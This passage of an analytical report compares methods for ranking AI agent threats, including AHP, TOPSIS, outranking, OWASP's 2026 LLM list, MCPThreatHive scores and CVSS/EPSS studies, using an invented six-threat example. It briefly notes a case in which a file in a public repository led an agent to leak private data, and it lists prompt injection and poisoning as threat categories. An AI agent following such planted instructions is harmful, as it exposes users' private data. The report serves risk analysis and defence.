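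| | Largest loss | Expected loss | Ease of reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Expected loss | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of reduction | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

Saaty calculates the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector. With three criteria, the analyst can get the same answer by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root and dividing each cube root by the sum of all three. The weights here are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10.

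The judgments contradict one another slightly. If largest loss is three times as important as expected loss, and expected loss is three times as important as ease of reduction, then largest loss should be nine times as important as ease of reduction, but the entry at the top right is 5. The AHP's consistency ratio compares such contradictions with those in random matrices. Here it is below 0.04, well under the usual limit of 0.10. A low ratio means that the judgments are largely consistent, but the managers may still have had the wrong ranges in mind, or none, when they made them.

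The analyst then compares the threats in pairs on each criterion, or divides measured values by their total, so that the threats' shares of each criterion add up to 1. In the six-threat example, with equal weights on expected loss and largest loss, this ranks the compromised tool (0.144) above the data leak (0.126). The weighted sum ranked the data leak higher using the same data and weights, so the difference comes from the scaling.

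The AHP's best-known rank reversal comes from Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a Short-coming of Saaty's Method of Analytic Hierarchies*. They compared three options on three equally weighted criteria. B came first with 0.47, followed by A with 0.45 and C with 0.08. When they added an exact copy of B, A moved into first place with 0.37, while B and its copy each scored 0.29.

The reversal occurs because shares have to add up to 1. On B's strongest criterion, adding the copy cut B's share from 0.82 to 0.45, because the copy took an equal share. On A's strongest criterion, where B was weak, the copy took only a small share, and A's share fell from 0.82 to 0.75. Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the highest value instead of the total, so that a copy would have no effect.

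Saaty and Vargas replied in *The Legitimacy of Rank Reversal* (1984) that a new option can reasonably change people's preferences, since a quality is worth less when several options offer it. They also gave an example in which Belton and Gear's version reversed a ranking. Saaty later added a mode to the AHP that scales each option's score against the best option's, for decisions in which copies should not matter.

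Saaty's defense makes sense for purchases, where scarcity is part of what people value, but it is hard to apply to a list of threats. A data leak costs the company the same whether the list has one entry for compromised tools or two, so adding the second entry gives the company no reason to worry less about either threat.

### Distances in TOPSIS

TOPSIS ranks threats by their distance from two imaginary threats, one with the most dangerous value on the list for each criterion and one with the least dangerous. In the six-threat example, the first has the data leak's expected loss and the cascade's largest loss.

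The analyst divides each value by the square root of the sum of the squared values for that criterion, then multiplies by the weight. The score uses ordinary straight-line distances:

closeness = distance from least dangerous / (distance from least dangerous + distance from most dangerous)

A score near 1 means a threat lies close to the most dangerous combination. With equal weights, the cascade scores 0.88, the data leak 0.28 and the compromised tool 0.27. When the cascade is removed, the compromised tool rises to 0.92 and the data leak only to 0.38, because the end points and the divisors both change. Mistaken deletion also overtakes runaway spending, 0.33 to 0.23. In *On Rank Reversal and TOPSIS Method* (2012), García-Cascales and Lamata suggest preventing such reversals by changing the scaling and fixing the two reference points beforehand.

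Fixed reference points matter most for a list that changes often. In *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Sahni and Das (2026) combine the AHP and TOPSIS to prioritize hostile targets in air defense, use fuzzy sets to represent vague attributes, and test the method in a simulation. Targets enter and leave such a list constantly, so a rank reversal could redirect defenses for no good reason. A company that adds and retires agents every month has the same problem, though its list changes more slowly.

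### Outranking

Outranking methods compare threats pair by pair on each criterion. In the simplest version of PROMETHEE, the threat with the higher value wins the comparison, however small the difference. Each win or loss is weighted by its criterion, and a threat's score is its weighted wins minus its weighted losses, divided by the number of other threats.

The compromised tool has the second-highest value on both criteria, so on each it wins four comparisons and loses one, a difference of 3. Its score of (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3) / 5 = 0.6 puts it first. The cascade wins all five comparisons on largest loss but only two of five on expected loss, and scores 0.4. Its largest loss is ten times the tool's, but it gets only one win for beating the tool on that criterion, regardless of the margin.

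These are the scores from the four methods, with ranks in parentheses and equal weights throughout:

| Threat | Weighted sum | AHP-style shares | TOPSIS | PROMETHEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading failure | 0.82 (1) | 0.52 (1) | 0.88 (1) | 0.4 (2=) |
| Data leak | 0.51 (2) | 0.13 (3) | 0.28 (2) | 0.4 (2=) |
| Compromised tool | 0.45 (3) | 0.14 (2) | 0.27 (3) | 0.6 (1) |
| Runaway spending | 0.34 (4) | 0.09 (4) | 0.21 (4) | −0.4 (5) |
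| Mistaken deletion | 0.24 (5) | 0.08 (5) | 0.15 (5) | −0.2 (4) |
| Payment fraud | 0.00 (6) | 0.04 (6) | 0.00 (6) | −0.8 (6) |

PROMETHEE also lets the analyst ignore differences that are too small to trust. If the company treats expected losses within $50,000 of each other as equal, the cascade no longer ranks below runaway spending or the compromised tool on that criterion. Its score rises to 0.5, which puts it first, and the compromised tool's score falls to 0.4. Such a threshold suits estimates as rough as those for agent threats, but it can change which threat ranks first.

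ELECTRE, another family of outranking methods, can include a veto. For example, the company could rule that no threat outranks another whose largest loss is more than $15 million higher. Suppose expected loss has a weight of 0.6, and a threat needs 60% of the weight to outrank another. The data leak has that 60%, but the veto stops it from outranking the cascade. The cascade has only 40%, so it does not outrank the data leak either. ELECTRE therefore leaves the pair unranked, which reflects the conflict between the criteria but is inconvenient for a company that needs a ranked list.

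In *Multi-attribute Decision Making* (1998), Zanakis and colleagues compared eight methods on the same simulated problems. Four versions of the AHP gave results similar to one another and fairly close to those of the weighted sum. ELECTRE differed most from the weighted sum overall, though the two often agreed on the top option. Rankings differed more when there were many options. In a separate test of rank reversal, the weighted sum did best, followed by TOPSIS, the AHP and ELECTRE. The weighted sum's result depended on ratings that were already on a common scale. The six-threat example shows what can happen when an analyst has to rescale the values each time.

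### Whose weights

MCDA makes the weights visible, but somebody still has to choose them, and people with different jobs may reasonably choose differently. *Seclens* (2026), which evaluates how well LLMs detect software vulnerabilities, uses separate weights for five roles. The profiles for a chief information security officer and a security researcher put most of their weight on detection and reasoning, while the one for a head of engineering balances detection with efficiency and robustness. A company could similarly produce one threat ranking for its finance department and another for its security team, then discuss the threats that the two teams rank differently.

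Some researchers now have LLMs make the comparisons. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) uses an LLM to simulate a panel of four specialists, including a security engineer and an operations manager, because consulting many real experts takes a lot of time. The simulated panel makes the 45 comparisons needed to weigh ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, which are practice environments for cyber defense.

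One prompt in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) has the LLM choose three to five criteria itself, then weight them and score the options. The result can be a useful first draft. But the weights should reflect a particular organization's priorities, and a consistent matrix from an LLM is no evidence that they do. The company's managers would still have to check the trade-offs between criteria that the weights imply.

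### Votes and incidents in the OWASP list

OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for LLM applications combines two criteria, weighting practitioners' votes three times as heavily as recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. About 14% of the records had too little detail for the project's classifiers to sort.

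OWASP's announcement says the list was tested against incidents but doesn't give the weights. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders gave incident data a quarter of the weight because the list is a consensus product, and one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They reasoned that a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier when votes and evidence are far apart, but not enough for imperfect data to determine the list.

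These are the changes from the previous edition, with the 2026 order as SC Media gives it:

| Entry | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
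| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

The incident data most clearly changed the rank of misinformation. Practitioners placed it near the bottom despite its many recorded incidents, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls this gap between votes and incidents the widest on the list. Unbounded consumption, in which an application uses far more computing resources than intended, rose further, but Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes that rise to practitioners' votes. Excessive agency also rose, but its rise cannot be credited to the incident data alone because votes and incidents agree on it.

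Mend.io concludes from the incident record that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. This goes beyond the evidence described, which concerns how often each type of failure appears. A category with many small errors could rank high by count but low by cost.

Prompt injection's first place is harder to reconstruct. It came first in the vote but outside the top ten by incidents. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, with a weight of 0.75 on votes and 0.25 on incidents, prompt injection would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 or worse. Sensitive information disclosure, the one entry on which Invicti says votes and data fully agree, would have scored 2 if it ranked second on both, and would then have taken first place. In that case, prompt injection would have stayed first only if incidents had less than a tenth of the weight.

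OWASP must therefore have combined the two kinds of evidence differently. If it used the number of votes, a large enough lead could have kept prompt injection first. Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti reports the scale, and the same 75% and 25% weights could produce a different winner on a different scale. OWASP's argument that good defenses keep successful attacks out of public databases is a reason to distrust the count for prompt injection, but it does not explain how the calculation put prompt injection first.

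Changes in rank also reflect changes in definition. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images and audio, and data poisoning now includes attacks on fine-tuning. Improper output handling fell from fifth place in 2025 to tenth in 2026, although OWASP broadened the category. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, called this "a relative move on a crowded list". A company that had scheduled work on output handling because of its 2025 rank would be wrong to cancel that work because of the drop.

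### Adjustable weights in MCPThreatHive

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCPThreatHive*, present an open-source platform with weights that users can change. It covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. The platform collects reports of attacks, and an LLM matches them to a list of 38 threat patterns and rates four factors. The default formula is a weighted sum:

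R = 0.35 × severity + 0.30 × success rate + 0.20 × persistence + 0.15 × ease of exploitation

The platform multiplies R by 1.20 for attacks that work by influencing the LLM's reasoning, by 1.15 for attacks that chain several tools together, and by 1.10 for attacks that are hard to observe. It then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 10 and caps it at 10. A score of at least 9 is Critical, and a score from 7 to below 9 is High.

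The four factors have different ranges, so the weights give a misleading impression of their influence:

| Factor | Weight | Lowest to highest value | Largest effect on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.35 | 0.14 to 1 | 0.30 |
| Success rate | 0.30 | 0 to 1 | 0.30 |
| Persistence | 0.20 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.10 |
| Ease of exploitation | 0.15 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.10 |

Severity has a higher weight than success rate, but both can change the score by the same maximum amount. The same is true of persistence and ease of exploitation. Even if a user doubled the weight on persistence to make it matter more than success rate, it would still have less effect on the score.

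Adding the factors also means that an attack can get a high score without ever succeeding. An attack that only an insider could attempt, with the highest severity, permanent effects and a success rate of zero, has an R of 0.60. If it tries to influence the LLM's reasoning, its final score is 7.2, or High. Multiplying severity by success rate would give it a score of zero.

Shen and colleagues calculate the score for direct prompt injection as an example. Its values are 0.86 for severity, 0.85 for success rate, 0.75 for persistence and 1 for ease of exploitation, which give an R of 0.855. Multiplying R by 10 gives 8.55, which would rate the threat as High. The multiplier of 1.20 raises the score to 10.26, which the platform caps at 10, so the threat is rated Critical.

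Prompt injection is rated Critical whatever weights the user chooses. The lowest of its four values is 0.75, so R is at least 0.75 with any weights that add up to 1, and the final score is at least 0.75 × 1.20 × 10 = 9.0. A sensitivity test that varied only the weights would make the rating look very secure, although the rating depends on the 1.20 multiplier.

The platform's displays use two more aggregation rules. A heat map adds up the scores of all the threats in a cell, while a three-dimensional view sets each building's height by the highest score. An area with five threats scoring 4 each would look more serious on the heat map than an area with a single threat scoring 10, but less serious in the three-dimensional view. Splitting a threat into several entries would also raise the total on the heat map without changing the building's height.

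Shen and colleagues tested the platform on one known incident, in which a file in a public code repository led an agent to leak data from a private one. The platform gave the attack the same classification as experts had. The test did not cover the weights or multipliers, so it provides no evidence that the default ranking is better than any other.

### Trying every weight

If nobody can justify one set of weights, an analyst can consider the full range of possible weights. The analyst usually draws thousands of random sets of weights, ranks the options with each, and reports how often each option takes each rank, which is called its rank acceptability. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen introduced this approach in *SMAA – Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis* (1998), and Lahdelma and Salminen extended it from first place to every rank in *SMAA-2* (2001).

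With two criteria, the shares can be calculated exactly. The table uses the original scaled values for the six threats and lets the weight on largest loss take any value from 0 to 1, with the rest of the weight on expected loss:

| Threat | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading failure | 72.6% | 11.2% | 12.0% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Data leak | 27.4% | 43.6% | 27.2% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% |
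| Compromised tool | 0% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runaway spending | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 83.7% | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| Mistaken deletion | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 10.3% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Payment fraud | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Only the cascade or the data leak can rank first. The full ranking is the same for any weight on largest loss between 28% and 70%, so managers who prefer different weights within that range don't need to agree on one.

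The percentages are shares of the possible weights, with every weight treated as equally plausible. They are not probabilities that a threat is the most serious. If the managers agree that largest loss should have at least half the weight, the data leak can no longer come first, and the compromised tool comes second for 58% of the remaining weights.

Even when the analyst tries every weight, the results still depend on the range of each criterion. With the cascade on the list, the data leak outranks the compromised tool for 71% of the weights. When the cascade is removed and largest loss is rescaled, the compromised tool outranks the data leak for 80% of them. The analyst should therefore fix the scales before varying the weights.

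SMAA can also vary the estimates, which may matter more than the weights. Cascading failure would rank first for only about half of the possible weights if cascades were a tenth as frequent as the company assumes, and for all of them if cascades were ten times as frequent.

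## The same six threats under every rule

Varying the weights in a multi-criteria score can put either of two of the six example threats in first place, while changing the rule can put any of four there. The table ranks the threats by expected loss, largest loss, cost-effectiveness (expected loss removed per dollar spent on the best control) and multiplied score on the 5 × 5 matrix. An equals sign marks a tie.

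| Threat | Expected loss | Largest loss | Cost-effectiveness | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak through prompt injection | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1= |
| Compromised third-party tool | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1= |
| Runaway spending by a looping agent | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5= |
| Cascading failure across linked agents | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5= |
| Mistaken deletion of production data | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Payment fraud through a hijacked agent | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

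Data leaks, compromised tools, runaway spending and cascading failure each rank first or joint first in at least one column, so a manager who favored any of the four could find a respectable rule to support the choice. Of the 15 pairs that six threats form, only mistaken deletion and payment fraud keep the same order in all four columns, with mistaken deletion always ranked higher. Real rankings may differ much less from rule to rule than these invented ones.

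### Measuring the disagreement

Kendall's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree by comparing every pair of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and exactly reversed ones have −1. Shuffling one of the lists at random gives 0 on average. Expected loss and largest loss put eight of the 15 pairs in the same order and seven in opposite orders, so their correlation is (8 − 7) / 15 = 0.07. These are the values for all the rules, with tied pairs counted as neither agreement nor disagreement:

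| | Largest loss | Cost-effectiveness | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.07 | −0.2 | 0.33 |
| Largest loss | | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cost-effectiveness | | | −0.2 |

The rankings by largest loss and by cost-effectiveness differ the most, with only three pairs of threats in the same order. In the example, the threat with the smallest losses has the cheapest control, and the threat with the largest losses has an expensive control that achieves little.

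The coefficient weights every pair of threats equally. A disagreement over the order of runaway spending and cascading failure, whose expected losses differ by $12,000 a year, lowers it as much as a disagreement over the order of data leaks and payment fraud, whose expected losses differ by $276,000.

### Three causes of disagreement

Ranking by expected loss and ranking by largest loss reflect different attitudes to risk, and even a small change in attitude can alter the order. If the company raises every loss to the power 1.1 before averaging, a loss ten times as large counts about 12.6 times as much. Cascading failure then moves from fourth place to first, ahead of compromised tools and data leaks. The choice between a power of 1 and 1.1 depends on how much harder a large loss would be for the company to bear than several small ones with the same total, which more data on cascades would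 not show.

Cost-effectiveness is for deciding what to buy next, and its order in the example has very little to do with how dangerous the threats are. If the company ignored expected loss and ranked controls by the share of a threat that each dollar removes, mistaken deletion and payment fraud would swap places and the other four threats would not move. A manager can consistently believe that cascading failure is the most severe threat and that the company should buy the $5,000 control for looping agents first.

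The matrix differs from expected loss largely because it discards information. Adding the category numbers instead of multiplying them removes the matrix's four reversals but leaves seven pairs tied. The company has to go back to the frequencies and losses it used to choose the categories to break those ties.

Of the three causes, only lost information is an error, so better arithmetic can fix only this kind of disagreement. Even then, a company that never had more than rough categories has no finer figures to recover. Attitude to risk can also contribute to the disagreement in a matrix like MAESTRO's, which gives rare catastrophes a high priority, but not in this grid, which ranks cascading failure joint last.

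### Uncertain estimates

People who agree on a rule can still get different rankings if their estimates differ. In the example, the expected-loss ranking is especially sensitive to errors in the estimates because the highest value is only 3.4 times the lowest. A threefold error in the frequency of compromised tools, runaway spending, cascading failure or mistaken deletion could put that threat anywhere from first to last. The same error would move a threat by at most one place in the cost-effectiveness ranking. In the ranking by largest loss, a threefold error in one threat's largest loss would also move it by at most one place.

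In practice, several estimates will be wrong at once. Suppose the errors are independent and log-normal, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. For largest loss, the errors are in that amount, and for the other two rules they are in the frequencies. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs would be in the wrong order on average, and repeats the calculation for a factor of ten:

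| Rule | Highest value ÷ lowest | Wrong pairs, factor of 3 | Wrong pairs, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Cost-effectiveness | about 110 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Largest loss | about 17,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

When estimates may be off by a factor of ten, ranking the threats by expected loss is not much better than chance, since a random order would get 7.5 of the 15 pairs wrong on average. Changing the rule has a larger effect. Replacing expected loss with largest loss reverses seven pairs, and replacing it with cost-effectiveness reverses nine.

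A stable ranking is not necessarily a good one. An alphabetical list of threats, for example, would stay the same however wrong the estimates were. Ranking by largest loss is stable partly because it leaves out frequency, which is often the hardest figure to estimate. Estimates of the largest losses may also be more than ten times too high or too low. Murray and colleagues, who asked experts to estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, warn that extreme events are difficult to judge intuitively.

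Among broader AI risks, uncertainty can affect the ranking more than the choice of rule does. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The same answers can therefore produce different rankings by average severity and by probability of catastrophe.

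Competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race to deploy AI, ties for first by average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Its probability of catastrophe by 2030 is 16.6%, behind dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and power centralization (18.0%). But the 95% confidence intervals for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) and power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap almost completely, and the five highest average severities lie within 0.05 points of one another. These differences are too small to show that the two rules really disagree.

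Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to name their three greatest concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but 20th by average severity. This gap is larger, but the aggregation rule is not the only possible explanation. Every expert could choose from all 24 risks when naming concerns, whereas only experts with relevant knowledge rated each risk's severity.

### Comparisons on real software flaws

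Researchers have compared scoring systems more thoroughly for software flaws, because public databases hold several scores for the same flaw. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, studied 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed from April to July 2024. They compared CVSS with three other systems:

- EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days.
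- SSVC, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, uses a decision tree to recommend one of four levels of urgency, from "Track" to "Act".
- The Exploitability Index combines a neural network's reading of the flaw's description with the product's history of exploited flaws. (Microsoft has a separate index with the same name.)

The four systems agreed very little. Rank correlations were weak to moderate between CVSS and both EPSS and the Exploitability Index, and weaker for most other pairs. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Tied scores made some lists longer than 100, with 198 flaws on the CVSS list and 279 on an SSVC list. Four unrelated lists of about these sizes would share two or three flaws by chance, so an overlap of five is very weak evidence of agreement.

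Koscinski and colleagues also sorted the scores into categories and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement. These values overstate the disagreement for anyone who only needs a ranking. Most EPSS probabilities are very low and most CVSS scores are fairly high, so the two systems could rank every flaw identically and still put almost all of them in different categories.

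In SSVC, one of the systems, a company's own circumstances can greatly change a flaw's label. Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in a US government catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. When the researchers assumed that a flaw would seriously affect an organization's mission and public well-being, SSVC gave all 13 its most urgent label. When they assumed a low impact, none of the 13 got that label and five got the least urgent one.

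Differences in what the systems measure explain part of the disagreement. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared scores for 113 flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that attackers disrupted in 2015. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1. Two versions of CVSS correlated at 0.82 for impact and 0.86 for exploitability. EPSS, extended to a full year, correlated at 0.77 with IronMiner, a commercial score that also estimates exploitation. Both correlated only moderately with CVSS. IronMiner belongs to Lockheed Martin, which employs three of the six researchers.

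SSVC correlated weakly with everything else in that study. Hellsten and colleagues attribute this to SSVC's focus on decisions. SSVC also gave at least three quarters of the flaws the same label, and the resulting loss of information may be another reason.

The effect of lost information is clearer in Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, who asked which flaws a security team would examine if it had time for only 5% of them. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, then counted how many of the selected flaws entered the US catalog in the next 180 days:

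| | March–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws on both lists | 268 | 135 |
| Later exploited flaws, CVSS list | 5 of 40 | 4 of 11 |
| Later exploited flaws, EPSS list | 16 of 40 | 3 of 11 |

The lists shared 14% of their places in 2025 and 18% in early 2026, compared with about 5% for random lists. In 2025, so many flaws had a CVSS score of 9.8 that the score determined only 241 of the 1,919 places. A tie-breaking rule that favored flaws published earlier filled the rest. The best choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS list's result from 5 to 9, still well below EPSS. In early 2026, the CVSS result could have been anything from 1 to 5, so the tie-breaking rule determined which system did better.

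EPSS may be more useful for ordering flaws than for warning that a particular attack is likely, which would explain why the two studies of it seem to conflict. Koscinski and colleagues concluded that it predicts exploitation poorly, because only 19.9% of 1,226 exploited flaws had reached a probability of 50% before entering the catalog. But a flaw can rank highly with a much lower probability than that. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, one flaw ranked in the top 5% a week after publication with a probability of only 3.5%, and it entered the catalog three months later.

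The same flaw also shows how a change of input can look like a disagreement between systems. A week after publication, an outside provider's CVSS score for it was 9.9, high enough to put it on the CVSS list. By day 30, the researchers' reconstruction used a new score of 8.8 from the US vulnerability database, and the flaw dropped off the list.

Even one person's ratings may not be stable. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. The difference between two published scores therefore reflects the raters as well as the systems.

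### From software flaws to agent threats

These studies make it plausible that rankings of agent threats will also disagree when they measure different things or produce many ties, but they do not show by how much. None compares average losses with worst cases or includes the price of a fix, so they provide no evidence on how much attitude to risk or cost-effectiveness would reorder a real company's list.

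A score designed for agents can produce nearly the same order as CVSS. *SkillVetBench* (2026) reports average ratings for seven categories of flaws in skills, which are add-ons for agents. Each category has a CVSS score and ratings from 0 to 3 on five agent-specific dimensions. Adding up the five ratings gives the same order as CVSS, except that data exposure and supply chain flaws change places at the bottom. The two scores rank 20 of the 21 pairs of categories in the same order, for a Kendall correlation of 0.90.

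The scores still differ on how serious some categories are. Data exposure averages 1.84 on CVSS and supply chain flaws 2.30, both in the Low range, but an LLM that reviewed the skills rated them suspicious. A company that ignored everything below Medium would miss both categories, even though the two rankings almost match. The averages may also hide larger differences in the scores for individual flaws.

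Older scoring systems may also fail to distinguish between attacks on AI. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS, SSVC and two other systems to 56 attacks on LLMs, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning. Scores varied little across the attacks, which the researchers take as a sign that many of the factors do not suit such attacks. They averaged ratings from three LLMs and then reviewed them, and the averaging may have evened out some differences. Some of the attacks may also be about equally serious.

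The comparison with software is weakest for threats that need no attacker. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a known flaw, and the US catalog lists flaws they have exploited. Neither covers an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake or overspends because it is stuck in a loop. For those threats, a company's own bills and logs are a better check on a ranking than any of the software scores.

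## A defensible way to set priorities

A company still has to allocate its budget when each rule ranks the threats differently, and it should be able to explain its choice to someone who prefers another rule. The procedure below ranks ordinary threats by expected loss, handles threats that could ruin the company separately, and shows how much the result depends on the rule and the estimates.

1. State the decision that the ranking is for.
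2. List loss events, with threats as the paths to them.
3. Estimate frequency, loss and the cost of reduction as ranges.
4. Take out any loss the company could not survive, and decide on it separately.
5. For the rest, choose the set of controls that removes the most expected loss within the budget.
6. Repeat the analysis with other rules and estimates, and report ranges of ranks and ties.
7. Use a risk matrix only for display, and do no arithmetic on ordinal ratings.
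8. Repeat the ranking when an agent gains tools, permissions or links to other agents.

There is evidence for several of these steps, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

### The decision and the list

A company might want a ranking to fund controls, to approve a deployment or to report to its board. For funding, it needs a set of purchases that fits the budget. Approval is a yes-or-no decision about one agent, so it depends on whether the agent's risk is acceptable, not where it falls in a list. A board mostly needs to know how large the losses could be and which choices it has to make itself. Writing down which decision the ranking is for takes minutes and helps prevent misreadings, such as a manager concluding that runaway spending is the company's most serious threat because the control for it is the best value.

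The list should consist of loss events so that the company counts each loss once. Ghosh and colleagues offer a useful starting point by pairing security failures with the harm each can cause. For example, a poisoned memory can lead an agent to make unsafe decisions based on a false history. They also include harm that involves no attacker, which a list that started from attacks would miss. In one example, an agent asked to plan an efficient day cancels the user's doctor's appointment. A small team can probably draft its list in one meeting by going through everything its agents can pay, delete, send or change, and asking what loss a mistake or an attack would cause.

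### Getting estimates from people

For threats with little history, the company has to rely on judgment. Structured expert elicitation methods collect judgments in a way that keeps one confident person from deciding the result. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using LLMs as expert panels, traces these methods to the Delphi method of the 1960s, in which experts make estimates over several rounds and receive anonymous feedback between rounds. It describes such methods as standard in high-stakes fields such as nuclear regulation.

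In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Barrett, Murray and colleagues used a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert answered four questions: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they were that the truth lay between the two limits. According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts first make their estimates alone, and the four questions are meant to reduce overconfidence.

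The resulting range describes the expert's uncertainty about the long-run average, not how much the quantity varies from year to year. A range of 0.5 to 5 data leaks a year means the average could be anywhere in between. Even if the company knew that the average was exactly 2, some years would have no leaks and others four.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so an analyst has to convert their ranges before comparing them. A simple way is to stretch each side of the range in proportion:

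adjusted lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 90 / stated confidence

adjusted highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 90 / stated confidence

Suppose an expert's best guess is 2 leaks a year, with a range of 1 to 4 and 60% confidence. The 90% range is then 0.5 to 5. (If the formula produces a negative frequency, the analyst can do the same calculation with logarithms.)

An estimator is well calibrated if about 90% of their 90% ranges contain the true value. If only 12 of 20 such ranges contain it, the ranges are too narrow. Training can help, but the skill may not carry over to other subjects. In a 1980 study by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received feedback after each session. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several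 related tasks and not at all to two others. A company should therefore have its estimators practice by predicting events involving its own agents, such as next month's blocked attacks and looping incidents, instead of answering general knowledge questions. Nobody can check calibration on cascading failures this way, because they happen too rarely.

The full method is a lot of work for a small team. One of Barrett and colleagues' models, for ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a rationale. Barrett and colleagues reduced the work by not asking about factors whose baseline probability was at least 85%. In the six-threat example, the company needs six frequencies, six average losses and ten figures for how much the controls achieve, including the control that narrows agents' permissions. With four answers for each, every person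 gives 88 numbers per round.

It takes less work to start with rough ranges, find which of them could change the decision, and use the full method only for those. An LLM panel takes even less work, but *Scalable Delphi* mentions an earlier study in which LLMs' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

For a threat like cascading failure, the ranges are largely invented, and careful questioning does not turn a guess into a measurement. But the company does not need an accurate estimate if its decision would be the same anywhere in a generous range. If the decision changes within the range, the company has learned which figure to investigate and what to admit to the board. Relying on invented ranges is hardest to defend when they are too narrow, because the decision then looks safer than it is.

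### Losses the company could not survive

The survival limit is the largest loss the company could absorb and stay in business. Suppose the company in the example has $15 million in reserves and could get another $35 million from insurance and loans. Its limit is then $50 million, and only the $100 million cascade exceeds it.

The company takes cascading failure off the main list and asks a separate question about it, which is whether to link its agents at all. The table assumes that controls make cascades rarer:

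| Choice | Yearly chance of a $100 million cascade | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Link the agents, with no new controls | 0.16% | 4.7% |
| Link them and narrow their permissions | 0.11% | 3.3% |
| Link them, narrow permissions and buy the cascade control | 0.08% | 2.5% |
| Do not link them | 0% | 0% |

If the two controls reduced the damage instead, together they would bring the worst cascade down to $52.5 million, which is still above the limit, so only keeping the agents apart removes the danger.

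Keeping the agents unlinked means giving up the useful work they could have done together. By expected loss, linking them is worthwhile if that work is worth more than $288,000 a year, so a company that ranks threats this way could accept a chance of ruin without discussing it. The board may still accept that chance, but it should do so knowingly. It could also allow small, isolated groups of linked agents, provided that no cascade could then cost more than $50 million. The cascade would then return to the main list with the smaller loss.

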